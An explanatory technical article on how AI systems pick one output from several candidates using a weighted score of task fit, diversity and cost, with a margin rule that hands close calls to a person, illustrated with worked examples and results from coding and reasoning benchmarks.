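# Choosing among AI-generated candidates with a weighted score, and when to ask a person

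## How a system picks one output from several

In best-of-N selection, an AI system produces N outputs for the same task, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The outputs, called candidates, may be answers to a question, patches for a software bug or plans for a project. The model or agent that produces them is called the generator. The method works because a language model's output is partly random, so eight identical requests can produce eight different attempts, some right and some wrong.

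One possible score is a weighted sum of three terms: how well a candidate does the task, how much it differs from the other candidates, and its cost, which is subtracted. A separate rule asks a person to choose when the two highest scores are close. These parts come from different fields, including machine learning, decision analysis and research on classifiers that may decline to answer. No published study appears to test the three terms and the rule together, so the evidence is about individual parts.

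Commercial coding tools already generate several candidates. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can produce several responses to one task and let the user pick, according to a company announcement quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Once all parallel agents have finished, version 2.2 of the code editor Cursor evaluates every run and recommends one, with a comment explaining the choice, according to Cursor's *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*.

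Some published benchmark results also depend on selection. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, solved 77.2% of the 500 software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with single attempts and 82% with parallel attempts. According to Research & Development World, the parallel procedure draws several attempts, discards any patch that breaks the visible regression tests (which check that existing features still work), and uses a scoring model to choose among the rest. The discarding step is a hard check, a pass/fail test that removes any failing candidate regardless of its other scores.

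### What a good choice is worth

A developer applies only one patch to a bug, however many the system wrote, because checking and reviewing every candidate takes time. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how many fixes this can lose by pooling patches from six coding systems on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. For 443 of the issues, at least one patch in the pool was a successful fix. The best single system fixed 396, but it can be identified as the best only from the final results. Picking a patch at random for each issue would fix 388.0 on average.

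Pooling therefore made 47 more fixes available than the best single system produced, but the correct patches still had to be identified. Using a judge, a model asked to rate or compare candidates, yielded 396 fixes in this test, the same number as the best single system. The paper's own method, PatchFusion, looks for edits that recur across candidates. It fixed 421 issues when it had to return one of the submitted patches unchanged, and 426 when it could also combine parts of several.

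Panchal (2026), in *FunDM*, ran a similar test with a single generator and more attempts per task, using 799 recorded runs of 100 coding tasks, eight for every task but one. Choosing a run at random solves 54.9 tasks on average. The judge, a model far smaller than the generator, reads the task and the recent text of each run, estimates how likely the final changes are to pass hidden tests, and picks the run with the highest estimate. Its choices solved 74 tasks. A perfect selector would solve all 100, because the set includes only tasks with both passing and failing runs. In ordinary work, some tasks have no passing run, so even a perfect selector would not solve them all. A score can also do worse than random choice, as one ready-made selector did in the same test, solving 44 tasks.

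It helps to express such results as a share of the available gain, which is the difference between random choice and perfect choice. Panchal's judge gained 19.1 of a possible 45.1 tasks, or 42%. The judge that Yang and colleagues tested gained 8 of a possible 55 issues, about 15%. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls this share "recovery" and found 21.0% for a judge choosing among four chatbot responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The pools differ too much to rank the judges, but all three judges missed more than half of the available gain.

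Perfect choice is a hard limit for any method that only selects. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) gives the short proof. Score a correct candidate 1 and an incorrect one 0. On every task the selected candidate scores at most as high as the best candidate in the pool, so a selector's average accuracy cannot exceed the share of tasks for which the pool holds a correct candidate. A better selector can approach that share, but only new candidates can raise it. (PatchFusion can get past the limit on a few issues because recombining pieces creates new candidates.)

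The most that selection can add to accuracy varies a great deal from task to task. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, drew five candidates for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. The first candidate was right 72.33% of the time, and a perfect selector would have been right 84.07% of the time. A judge from the generator's own model family reached 75.83%, while running the candidates against the problems' public tests reached 80.47%. The judge replaced 199 wrong first answers with right ones, but it also replaced 98 right ones with wrong ones. Selecting by public tests produced 235 improvements and no losses. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, perfect selection would have added only 3.03 points, because all five answers were identical in 87.54% of the pools. The judge there did slightly worse than keeping the first answer,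 so on a task like that, drawing five candidates mostly just multiplies the cost of generation by five.

### The score and the margin rule

The composite score turns each candidate into one number:

S = w_f × fit + w_d × diversity − w_c × cost

Fit, or task fit, is how well the candidate meets the task's requirements, as measured by tests, judges or other evidence. Diversity is how much the candidate differs from the rest of the pool. Cost is the resources needed to produce or use the candidate. All three run from 0 to 1, and the weights w_f, w_d and w_c are non-negative and add up to 1.

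The system computes the composite score S for every candidate and ranks them by it. The margin is the first-ranked candidate's score minus the second's. If the margin is at least δ, the escalation threshold, the system picks the first-ranked candidate. Otherwise it escalates, meaning it hands the choice to a person. Fixing the sum of the weights matters here because doubling all three weights would double every margin without changing the ranking, and the same δ would then send fewer cases to people.

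The published formula most similar to this one is in *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), which presents a framework for deploying language models in high-stakes work such as criminal justice. Komarla and Szymanski add weighted quality scores, subtract weighted cost and waiting time, and choose the option with the highest total. Their options are whole models, one of which will then serve a class of similar tasks, and their formula has no diversity term or margin rule. They demonstrate the framework on real deployments, which is stronger evidence that a weighted score is practical than that any particular set of weights is right.

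*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested a margin rule with a model in place of the person. In its workflow-planning experiments, a majority vote among the candidates made the default choice, and a verifying model could overturn it. When the verifier could overturn any vote, it fixed some errors but spoiled more correct decisions. Allowing it to act only when the two leading groups of candidates were close removed much of that harm but brought no reliable gain. The best threshold for closeness, picked with hindsight, added four correct cases across nine pools, which is well within chance. Thresholds picked on one part of the data and tried on the rest lost one case overall. The experiments did not include a person, who may know things the verifier does not, so it is unclear whether one would have done better with the same cases.

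### One pool under three sets of weights

Suppose a system has produced three candidates, P, Q and R, and δ is 0.05.

| Candidate | Fit | Diversity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

P does the task best but costs the most and differs least from the others. R is cheap and unusual and does the task less well. Q lies in between on all three measures. With weights of 0.6 for fit, 0.2 for diversity and 0.2 for cost, the score of P is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.480. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

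| Weights (fit / diversity / cost) | P | Q | R | Leader and margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.480 | 0.524 | 0.560 | R by 0.036 | The system asks a person |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.630 | P by 0.008 | The system asks a person |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.700 | P by 0.060 | The system takes P |

Every row has the same candidates, and only the weights change. The weights determine which candidate the system picks and whether it sends the case to a person.

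When the diversity and cost weights are kept equal to each other and the fit weight rises from 0 to 1, R wins until the fit weight reaches about 0.68, Q wins from there to about 0.77, and P wins above that. Q's lead never reaches 0.015, so every setting that favours Q also triggers escalation. Across the full range, the system asks a person whenever the fit weight is between about 0.57 and 0.96. Someone who adjusts the weights to reflect a preference about quality and price therefore also changes the reviewers' workload, perhaps without noticing.

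The weights also affect which candidates the reviewer chooses between. Under the 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 weights, R and Q lead with close scores, while P, which does the task best, comes last. If the system shows the reviewer only the top two, the reviewer won't see P.

### A clear lead among bad candidates

The margin compares candidates with one another and doesn't measure whether any of them is good enough. If the fit of each candidate in the example were 0.50 lower, P would be at 0.40, Q at 0.34 and R at 0.20. Under any fixed weights, all three scores would fall by the same amount, so the ranking and the margins would not change. On fit alone, P would still lead by 0.060, and the system would still accept it without asking anyone. Landesberg notes more generally that best-of-N depends on the relative order of the candidates for one prompt, and that a judge can get that order right even when its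 scores are all far too high or all far too low.

Picking the best candidate and judging whether it is good enough are separate abilities, and one recent experiment measured both. *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about data tables. Four agents write and run code, a model compares their results in pairs until two remain, and a final check either approves one result or rejects the whole pool. When the pool held at least one correct candidate, the system picked a correct one in 176 of 204 decisions (86.3%). In the 59 decisions where every candidate was wrong, it rejected the pool 6 times (10.2%) and accepted a wrong answer 53 times.

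Those 53 are three quarters of the wrong answers the system let through. Its rejections were also unreliable, since 11 of the 17 pools it rejected contained a correct answer. GRACE uses neither a weighted score nor a margin rule, so these figures are relevant only to how well a model can judge a pool. But there is reason to expect the same weakness in a system that relies on a similar model for its fit scores.

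The remedy is to add a minimum standard to the rule. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) applies such a standard before choosing among three offered answers. Its rule rejects all three if the estimated probability that none of them is right reaches a threshold, even when one of the answers has a higher probability than "none". Otherwise, it picks the likeliest answer.

Komarla and Szymanski likewise separate their release decision from their weighted score. A system must reach a minimum on every quality dimension as well as on average, because otherwise it could pass on its average while failing badly on one dimension.

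The minimum should apply to fit as well as to the composite score. Under the 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 weights, a candidate with a fit of 0.50, full diversity and no cost scores 0.500, while P, with a fit of 0.90, scores 0.480. Any minimum composite score that admits P would also admit the much weaker candidate.

With this addition, the system first removes candidates that fail a hard check, then removes those whose fit is below the minimum, and finally ranks the rest and looks at the margin. If only one candidate remains, there is no margin, and the minimum alone has to justify choosing it. In the original example, a minimum fit of 0.75 removes R. If the other values stay the same, the 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 weights then put Q ahead of P by 0.044, so the system still asks a person, but now about the two candidates that do the task best. In the lowered version, with P at 0.40, no candidate remains, so the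 system has to generate a new pool, decline the task or ask a person. Picariello and colleagues generated new candidates after giving each agent feedback about what had gone wrong, and almost half of the questions with a rejected pool eventually got a correct answer. The numbers were small, and recovery was more common where the rejected pool had already contained a correct candidate.

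## Task fit: what the main term measures

The task fit in the composite score is an estimate of how well a candidate does what it should. A bug fix should remove the bug without breaking anything else, and a research plan should be worth carrying out. The system has to estimate this because it must choose before the results are known, and those come later, from a benchmark's hidden tests or months of use.

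Three common ways to estimate task fit are to run tests on the candidates, ask a judge to rate each one separately, or ask a judge which of two is better. Each method can produce a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.9 could mean that a candidate passed 90% of its tests, earned 9 out of 10 from a judge, or won nine comparisons out of ten. If fit is the share of ten comparisons won, scores move in steps of 0.1, so one candidate can't lead another by 0.05.

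### Running tests

A test runs the candidate and checks the result. The share of tests passed can serve as the fit score, and some systems also use tests as hard checks. Tests are strong evidence when they cover the behaviour that matters, as the public tests mostly did in Hu's experiment on programming problems. But a new bug report rarely comes with a test that exposes the bug, so the system often has to write its own. If a model's patch is based on a wrong interpretation of the report, its test may be based on the same one.

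One way to reduce this problem is to test each patch with tests from other attempts. Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, describe a bug-fixing system that runs the same 27-billion-parameter model eight times on each issue. Every run produces a patch and two sets of tests. The bug tests should fail on the original code and pass once the bug is gone. The regression tests should pass both before and after the fix. The system then applies every run's tests to every run's patch. With K runs, this gives a K × K table in which row i, column j holds the result of patch i on the tests from run j. The score of patch i is the average across its row:

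fit_i = (1/K) × Σ_j (0.3 × B_ij + 0.7 × R_ij)

B_ij is the share of run j's bug tests that patch i passes, and R_ij is the same share for the regression tests. Bahrami and colleagues set the two weights by judgement. They reasoned that a patch that silently breaks something is the worse mistake once a team has merged it, and that bug tests written by the model are few and noisy. Trying seven nearby pairs of weights changed at most 5 of 500 outcomes.

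Here is an invented example with three runs. Each cell gives the bug-test pass rate and then the regression-test pass rate.

| Patch | Tests from run 1 | Tests from run 2 | Tests from run 3 | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.9 | 0.777 |
| 2 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.900 |

Each patch passes all the tests from its own run, so a score based only on those tests would be 1.0 for all three. The other runs' tests show that patch 1 probably fixes the wrong thing, and patch 2 scores slightly higher on them than patch 3.

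The weights also affect what counts as a low score. A patch that changes nothing passes every regression test and fails every bug test, so its fit is 0.7. A minimum fit that looks strict on another scale could therefore exclude few bad patches on this one.

Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a single run fixed 338.6 on average, and 408 were fixed by at least one of the eight runs. The patches the selector chose fixed 376, or 374 by the official evaluator's count. That is 92% of what a perfect selector would have fixed, but random choice would have reached 83%. The selector achieved 54% of the possible gain over random choice. Scoring each patch only on its own run's tests would have fixed an estimated 346 issues, or 11% of that gain.

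The tests often failed to distinguish between the best patches. On 304 of the 495 issues that the selector covered, at least two different patches scored within 0.001 of the top, and the system chose the shortest of them. Some of its success therefore came from preferring shorter patches. A baseline fixed 362 issues by ordering the candidates by size and taking the first, without using the tests to rank them.

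A margin rule based on this fit score alone would send all 304 of those cases to a person. Many would probably waste the person's time, because on 234 issues all eight runs had fixed the bug and any choice was right. A tie can mean that the tests are too weak to tell good patches from bad ones, or that the patches don't differ in any way that matters.

Of the 126 issues that remained unsolved on the official evaluator, 92 had no correct patch in the pool and 34 had one that the selector missed. In 115 cases, the chosen patch applied cleanly but left the bug in place, while only 6 broke something that had worked before. Such regressions may have been rare in the pool, or the regression tests may have caught most of them.

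### Rating one candidate at a time

Many tasks, such as writing an essay or a plan, have no tests to run. For these, a judge can read the task and one candidate and return a grade. Some systems use a single overall grade. Others give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and add up the weights of the criteria the candidate meets. Rating takes one judgement per candidate and can reveal that every candidate in the pool is poor.

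But ratings are prone to score compression, where a judge gives nearly everything the same high grade. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *You're Hired* while choosing language models for a team. A 7-billion-parameter model interviewed ten others, asking four questions each, and graded every interview from 1 to 10. Its instructions reserved grades of 9 and above for technically flawless answers. All ten models got 9 or 9.5, although their answers visibly differed in quality. These candidates were models rather than outputs for one task, but a judge that grades eight patches one by one could easily do the same.

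A margin rule can fail when grades are compressed into a narrow range. If the system divides these grades by 10 and gives fit a weight of 0.6, the best and worst candidates differ in weighted fit by only 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. When candidates have equal diversity and cost, none can lead by the required 0.05, so every case goes to a person. When they differ, a gap of 0.15 in diversity at a weight of 0.2 cancels the largest possible gap in fit. Diversity and cost then determine which candidate wins, even though fit has most of the weight in the formula.

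Larger pools make ties for the top score more common. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured this on GSM-Plus, a collection of school mathematics problems. Their judge marked each answer as right or wrong, and it accepted 96% of correct answers but also 35% of incorrect ones. The top score was tied in 56% of pools with two candidates, 80% with four, and 93% with eight.

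Ties between correct answers are harmless, but many of these ties included both right and wrong answers. With eight candidates, a perfect selector would have picked a correct answer 83.6% of the time. Choosing by the judge's separate score for each answer achieved 62.8%, and comparing answers in pairs achieved 75.5%.

A finer scale breaks ties without necessarily improving the judgements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges assess answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and were more repeatable in seven. But the stronger of the two judges was less accurate with ratings in all four of its settings, measured against the majority verdict of three more capable models. A margin computed from such ratings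 may therefore be larger but no more trustworthy.

Cao and colleagues tried to fix the compression by changing the judge's task. They showed it up to ten interview transcripts side by side, with the names removed, and told it to look for concrete differences, such as a missed edge case or an unsupported claim. It could give two candidates the same score only if it found no real difference between them. If any scores still matched, the judge had to rank the tied candidates and spread their scores slightly apart in a final step.

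Side-by-side scoring should help the judge notice differences by giving it something to compare against. But the forced ranking creates a problem for a margin rule, because the spreading method determines the size of each gap. If a system ranks ten candidates and spaces their fit scores evenly from 0 to 1, neighbours are always 0.111 apart, which is worth 0.067 at a weight of 0.6. When diversity and cost are equal, the leader always clears the 0.05 threshold, so the system never asks a person, even when the judge could barely tell the top two apart.

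### Comparing candidates in pairs

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also built a full selector around pairwise comparison and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, wrote eight patches for each issue, and the same model compared them. In its best setting, the procedure worked as follows:

1. A critic reads the issue and one patch, and votes yes or no on whether the patch fixes the bug without breaking anything. Each patch gets five votes, and the system drops any patch with no yes votes.
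2. A comparator reads the issue and two patches, and chooses one of them or declares a tie. It first has to suggest a cause for the bug and list what each patch changes. Its instructions are to prefer the smallest patch that works and to ignore how much effort a patch seems to show.
3. The comparator sees each pair in both orders. A patch wins only if the comparator prefers it both times, and any other result counts as a tie.
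4. Each win earns one point and a tie earns nothing. The patch with the most points is selected.

The total in the last step is the Copeland score. Among four patches, a patch that beats two rivals and ties with the third scores 2.

The third step deals with position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever candidate appears first or second. The bias can be large. When a different model compared patches on the same benchmark, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 74% of the time. Counting the disagreements as ties stops position from deciding a pair, but leaves fewer pairs with a winner.

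The full procedure fixed 76.4% of the issues. Random choice from the same pool would have fixed 68.4%, and perfect choice 79.0%, so the selector captured about 75% of the available gain. The paper reports 78.3% because it measures the gain from a separate single run that fixed 67.0%. The selector missed an available correct patch on only 13 of the 500 issues. Removing the patches that the critics unanimously rejected added only three fixed issues to the tournament's total.

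The judge behind these results can be quite unreliable on a single pair, but the paper shows mathematically how repeated votes can compensate. If a comparator picks the better of two candidates with probability 1/2 + σ, and its votes are independent, the chance that the majority of r votes is wrong is at most e^(−2rσ²). For σ = 0.40, roughly what the judge achieved on a set of competition mathematics problems, 11 votes bring this bound below 5%. For σ = 0.09, it takes about 185 votes.

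However, repeated votes from one model are unlikely to be independent. If the model misreads a patch once, it may well misread it again, in which case more votes reinforce the error. Consistent with this, in tournaments without critics the system fixed 75.5% of the issues with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen.

Giving the comparator more information improved its choices, although adding more votes did not. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this on a pool of patches written by another model, Qwen3.6-27B. They ran the comparator once with only the issue and the patches, and once with access to the rest of the code as well. With that access, its accuracy in choosing between a correct and an incorrect patch rose from 56% to 63%, excluding ties, and the share of issues fixed rose from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same candidates.

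Pairwise comparison can also do worse than a much simpler rule. On patches generated by Gemma-4-31B, choosing by comparison fixed 61.0% of the issues, while always choosing the shortest patch fixed 62.8%. On CommonGen, where the task is to write text that includes a set of required concepts, choosing by comparison lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The choices evidently depended on something other than whether the text included those concepts.

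A program that can check the requirement directly is usually the better choice. On Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks, a simple plan checker raised success from 59.5% to 99.0%. The full set of critics and comparators did equally well but used about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

Copeland scores also cause two problems in a composite score. First, they count how many rivals a candidate beat, but not how clearly it beat them. In a pool of eight, the highest possible score is 7, so a one-win lead becomes 0.143 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. At a fit weight of 0.6, that adds 0.086 to the margin, enough to clear a threshold of 0.05 even if the extra win was very narrow. Second, the scores are relative to the pool. Among eight wrong patches, one can still beat the other seven and score 1.0, so a system that uses Copeland scores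 needs tests or ratings to enforce a minimum fit.

A judge may also favour outputs from its own model family. If it adds the same bonus to every output from that family, the ranking doesn't change when all the candidates come from one generator, but the bonus could decide the result when they come from several. With a weight of 0.6 on fit, a bonus of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the total score, which would turn an exact tie into a lead that the system accepts without asking anyone. In either kind of pool, the bonus would also help weak candidates pass a minimum standard. The experiments by Hu and by Sunkaraneni and colleagues drew each pool from a single generator, so their selection results can't show how large the effect is.

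### Work that only experts can assess

For some work, even experts have no quick way to find out which candidate is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such case, proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with the one a researcher preferred.

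The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Rating proposals and comparing them gave nearly the same result here. Fable 5 reached 58% when it rated proposals one at a time and 60% when it compared them in pairs. Extra reasoning helped this model, which reached only 48% on pairs at its lowest effort setting.

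Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to the order of the proposals and to the models' focus on the question that had prompted them. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Under the rubric, the researchers were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did so despite seeing the same rubric. When the question was hidden, accuracy improved by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs. A judge used for best-of-N selection always compares pairs of this type, because all its candidates respond to the same task.

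The expert labels have limits too. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that about ten minutes per proposal was too little to form a considered opinion. The study scheduled 90 minutes of individual work and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, which averages ten minutes each.

The benchmark also leaves out close calls. It includes a pair only if the researcher who labeled it scored the two proposals at least two points apart, which raised agreement between researchers by about 15 percentage points. The 60% and 77% therefore apply only to pairs that at least one expert considered clearly unequal. Escalated cases have close scores, and if the candidates are also close in quality, experts will probably agree less than 77% of the time.

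## Diversity: when difference should count

Unlike fit, diversity can only be scored by comparing a candidate with other outputs. These can be the other candidates in the pool, the ones the system has already picked, or an archive from earlier rounds. The choice affects the score. For example, a plan unlike anything else in the pool may repeat one that the team rejected last week.

The system also needs a measure of similarity. For a maths problem, it can check whether two final answers match. For patches, Yang and colleagues compare the files that two patches touch and the names they edit, dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. For prose, it can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the lists. A simple diversity score is 1 minus the similarity to the closest item in the reference.

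### Picking a set with maximal marginal relevance

Search engines faced this problem first, because ten results with the same content are little better than one. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates* (2012) credits to Carbonell and Goldstein, builds a list one item at a time. With fit in place of relevance to a search query, each step adds the candidate c with the highest value of

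MMR(c) = λ × fit(c) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between c and any item already picked)

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value puts more emphasis on difference.

Suppose a system has to pick three of four research ideas, A, B, C and D, with λ = 0.65. A and B are nearly the same idea, with a similarity of 0.95. C has a similarity of 0.40 to both. D has a similarity of 0.20 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.30 to C.

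| Idea | Fit | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.585 (picked) | | |
| B | 0.88 | 0.572 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.488 | 0.348 (picked) | |
| D | 0.60 | 0.390 | 0.320 | 0.285 (picked) |

Ranking by fit alone would pick A, B and C. MMR skips B, the second-best idea, because A already covers it. MMR would pick B second only if λ were above about 0.81.

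The first step has no penalty because the list is still empty, so a system that keeps only one output picks the candidate with the best fit, whatever the value of λ. The composite score's diversity term, however, affects the choice even when there is only one winner.

The right λ depends on how many relevant items the list needs. *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity* (2012) uses a simplified model of relevance to derive λ = n/(n + 1) for a list that should contain at least n relevant items. That gives 0.5 for one item and 0.67 for two.

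*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026) used MMR to choose which research ideas to refine. A small language model wrote 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics, and MMR, with λ = 0.65, picked four per topic for a resource-intensive rewriting step. Fit was 1/(1 + rank), which falls quickly at the top of the list and then flattens. Fit differs by only 0.05 between ranks 3 and 4, so the fourth-ranked idea can overtake the third if its similarity to the ideas already picked is lower by about 0.09.

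The same small model then judged the results. Across the ten topics, MMR produced an average of 23.7 strong ideas that didn't duplicate one another. Refining four ideas picked at random produced 22.2, and refining all the ideas in the final list produced 21.8 while using about 10% more tokens than MMR. Picking ideas without refining them produced none.

Most of the benefit therefore came from refinement, and MMR added about 1.5 ideas to what random choice achieved. MMR produced a set with fewer duplicates, but its individual ideas were no better. When four other models rated a blinded sample from 1 to 9, ideas from the MMR runs averaged 6.77, against 6.91 for random choice and 7.01 for refining everything. The study didn't test the ideas beyond having models rate them, so it can't show whether any would have worked in practice.

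### When one answer is right

A maths problem usually has one correct answer, so a candidate's resemblance to the others is evidence that it is right. Majority voting draws several solutions and returns the most common final answer. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Wang and colleagues introduced the version for step-by-step reasoning by language models, called self-consistency. Voting works when wrong answers vary, because five correct solutions all end in the same number, while five mistakes may end in five different ones.

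A diversity bonus reverses this. Suppose eight attempts at a problem give the answers 42, 42, 42, 42, 42, 36, 40 and 48. A judge gives each a fit of 0.8, and all cost the same. If diversity is the share of the other attempts with a different answer, each 42 has a diversity of 3/7 and each of the other answers has a diversity of 1. With a diversity weight of 0.2, the total score of each unusual answer is 0.114 higher than that of each 42. The three unusual answers tie, so the margin is zero and the system asks a person, showing them two of the three answers least likely to be right. With a fit weight of 0.6, the judge would have to rate the 42s about 0.19 higher to cancel the difference.

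Agreement is weaker evidence when candidates share the same errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N voters, where p is each voter's chance of being right and ρ is the average correlation between them:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When votes are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. When ρ is 0.3, 15 votes reduce the variance only as much as 2.9 independent votes would, and no number of votes can reduce it more than 3.3 independent votes would.

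*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't justify a bonus for dissent, because the bonus would count against the majority answer whether it was right or wrong, and the majority was right on more than five questions for every one it got wrong.

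A better way to use diversity here is to draw candidates from several models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that combining models improves a vote only to the extent that it makes their errors less correlated. Samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Using several models can make the votes more independent, and the system can still favour the answer the models agree on.

Bug fixes are less clear-cut because two correct patches can look quite different, but agreement still helps. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Google uses on its internal bugs. The agent discards patches that fail its checks, groups those that are identical apart from naming and spacing, and picks one from the largest group, which amounts to a majority vote.

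The vote began to fail when the agent had to include a test for the bug in each patch. Patches with the same fix often had different tests, so they were split into small groups and lost to patches with no test. Cheng and colleagues tried two selectors that ignore the wording of the tests when grouping. On 120 bugs, the better one raised precision (the share of selected patches with both a plausible fix and a plausible test) from 0.08 to 0.16 and recall (the share of available successes that the selector found) from 0.57 to 0.71. Part of this gain may come from a preference for patches with tests, which one of the selectors applied within the winning group.

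Patches can also agree in part. *SERA* (2026) uses overlap to check training data without running tests, accepting a patch if it contains enough of the lines in a reference patch from another run. *CLIFFCOMPACTION* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to selection, using a small classifier to estimate each candidate's chance of success from 30 features. For bug fixes, nine of these features measure agreement within the pool, such as how many added lines a patch shares with the others and whether they change the same files.

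On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, single attempts by the model Kimi K2.6 succeeded 61.4% of the time. Choosing among three attempts with the classifier raised this to 69.7%, and perfect choice would have reached 74.2%. But the classifier had trained on another model's attempts at the same tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues used cross-validation, which tests on tasks left out of training, the success rate was 64.4%, or about five fewer tasks solved than with the original classifier. Training on a random quarter of the tasks gave 68.5% over all 89. Only four of the 30 features used on this benchmark measure agreement, so the whole gain can't be attributed to agreement. But the researchers report that line overlap made the selector substantially more accurate, and a diversity bonus would penalise that overlap.

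### How many different outputs the task needs

*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) examines when diversity helps in document search, where a system retrieves passages for a language model to read before it answers. The paper separates tasks where diversity is valuable in itself from those where it matters only if it improves the final answer. For the second kind, picking more varied passages usually made results worse when the pool had few near-duplicates. It helped when a question needed several pieces of evidence and near-duplicates were crowding some of them out.

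One question needed two articles, one on the 1925 Birthday Honours and one on George V. Picking the five closest matches returned the Birthday Honours lists for five different years and missed the article on George V. MMR with λ = 0.5 also missed it, because it picked articles that were different but irrelevant, including one on Edward VII. The paper's own method, which penalises a passage only for resembling a closer match, found both articles.

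Their rule estimates how many distinct passages the ordinary selection contains and diversifies only if that estimate is below the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. The estimate is always at least one, so the rule never diversifies when one piece is enough.

By the same reasoning, a candidate maths answer or bug fix that the system is about to submit should get no diversity bonus. But a researcher who wants four ideas to consider needs them to differ, so the bonus has a purpose in that case, whatever its size.

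Difference is also useful in a search that runs for several rounds, even if the search will eventually return one output. A failed patch that takes a new approach can be a better starting point than a fifth version of the current favourite. During the search, the system should base the diversity bonus on how much each candidate differs from the archive of earlier attempts. It should remove the bonus when making the final choice.

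### Near-duplicates and the margin

Near-duplicates are common in generated text. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, attribute this to a model's outputs concentrating around a few answers and styles, so that one answer appears in many wordings. If the top-scoring candidate has a near-duplicate, the duplicate comes second with almost the same score. The margin is then close to zero, so a system that uses a margin rule asks a person to make a choice that doesn't matter.

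The four ideas from the MMR example show this when the system has to pick only one and δ is again 0.05. The table compares keeping B as a separate candidate with merging it into A. Diversity is 1 minus the highest similarity to any other candidate, and the cost weight is 0.

| Weights (fit / diversity) | B | A | B | C | D | Leader and margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | Separate | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.750 | 0.600 | A by 0.020 | The system asks a person |
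| 1 / 0 | Merged | 0.900 | – | 0.750 | 0.600 | A by 0.150 | The system takes A |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | Separate | 0.730 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.620 | A by 0.010 | The system asks a person |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | Merged | 0.840 | – | 0.720 | 0.620 | A by 0.120 | The system takes A |

A diversity penalty lowers A's score as well as that of its copy, B. With weights of 0.8 on fit and 0.2 on diversity, adding B to the pool shrinks A's lead over C from 0.12 to 0.01. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A would beat C by 0.105 without B, but loses to C by 0.06 with B in the pool. The system then takes C without asking anyone, although C's fit is 0.15 lower than A's.

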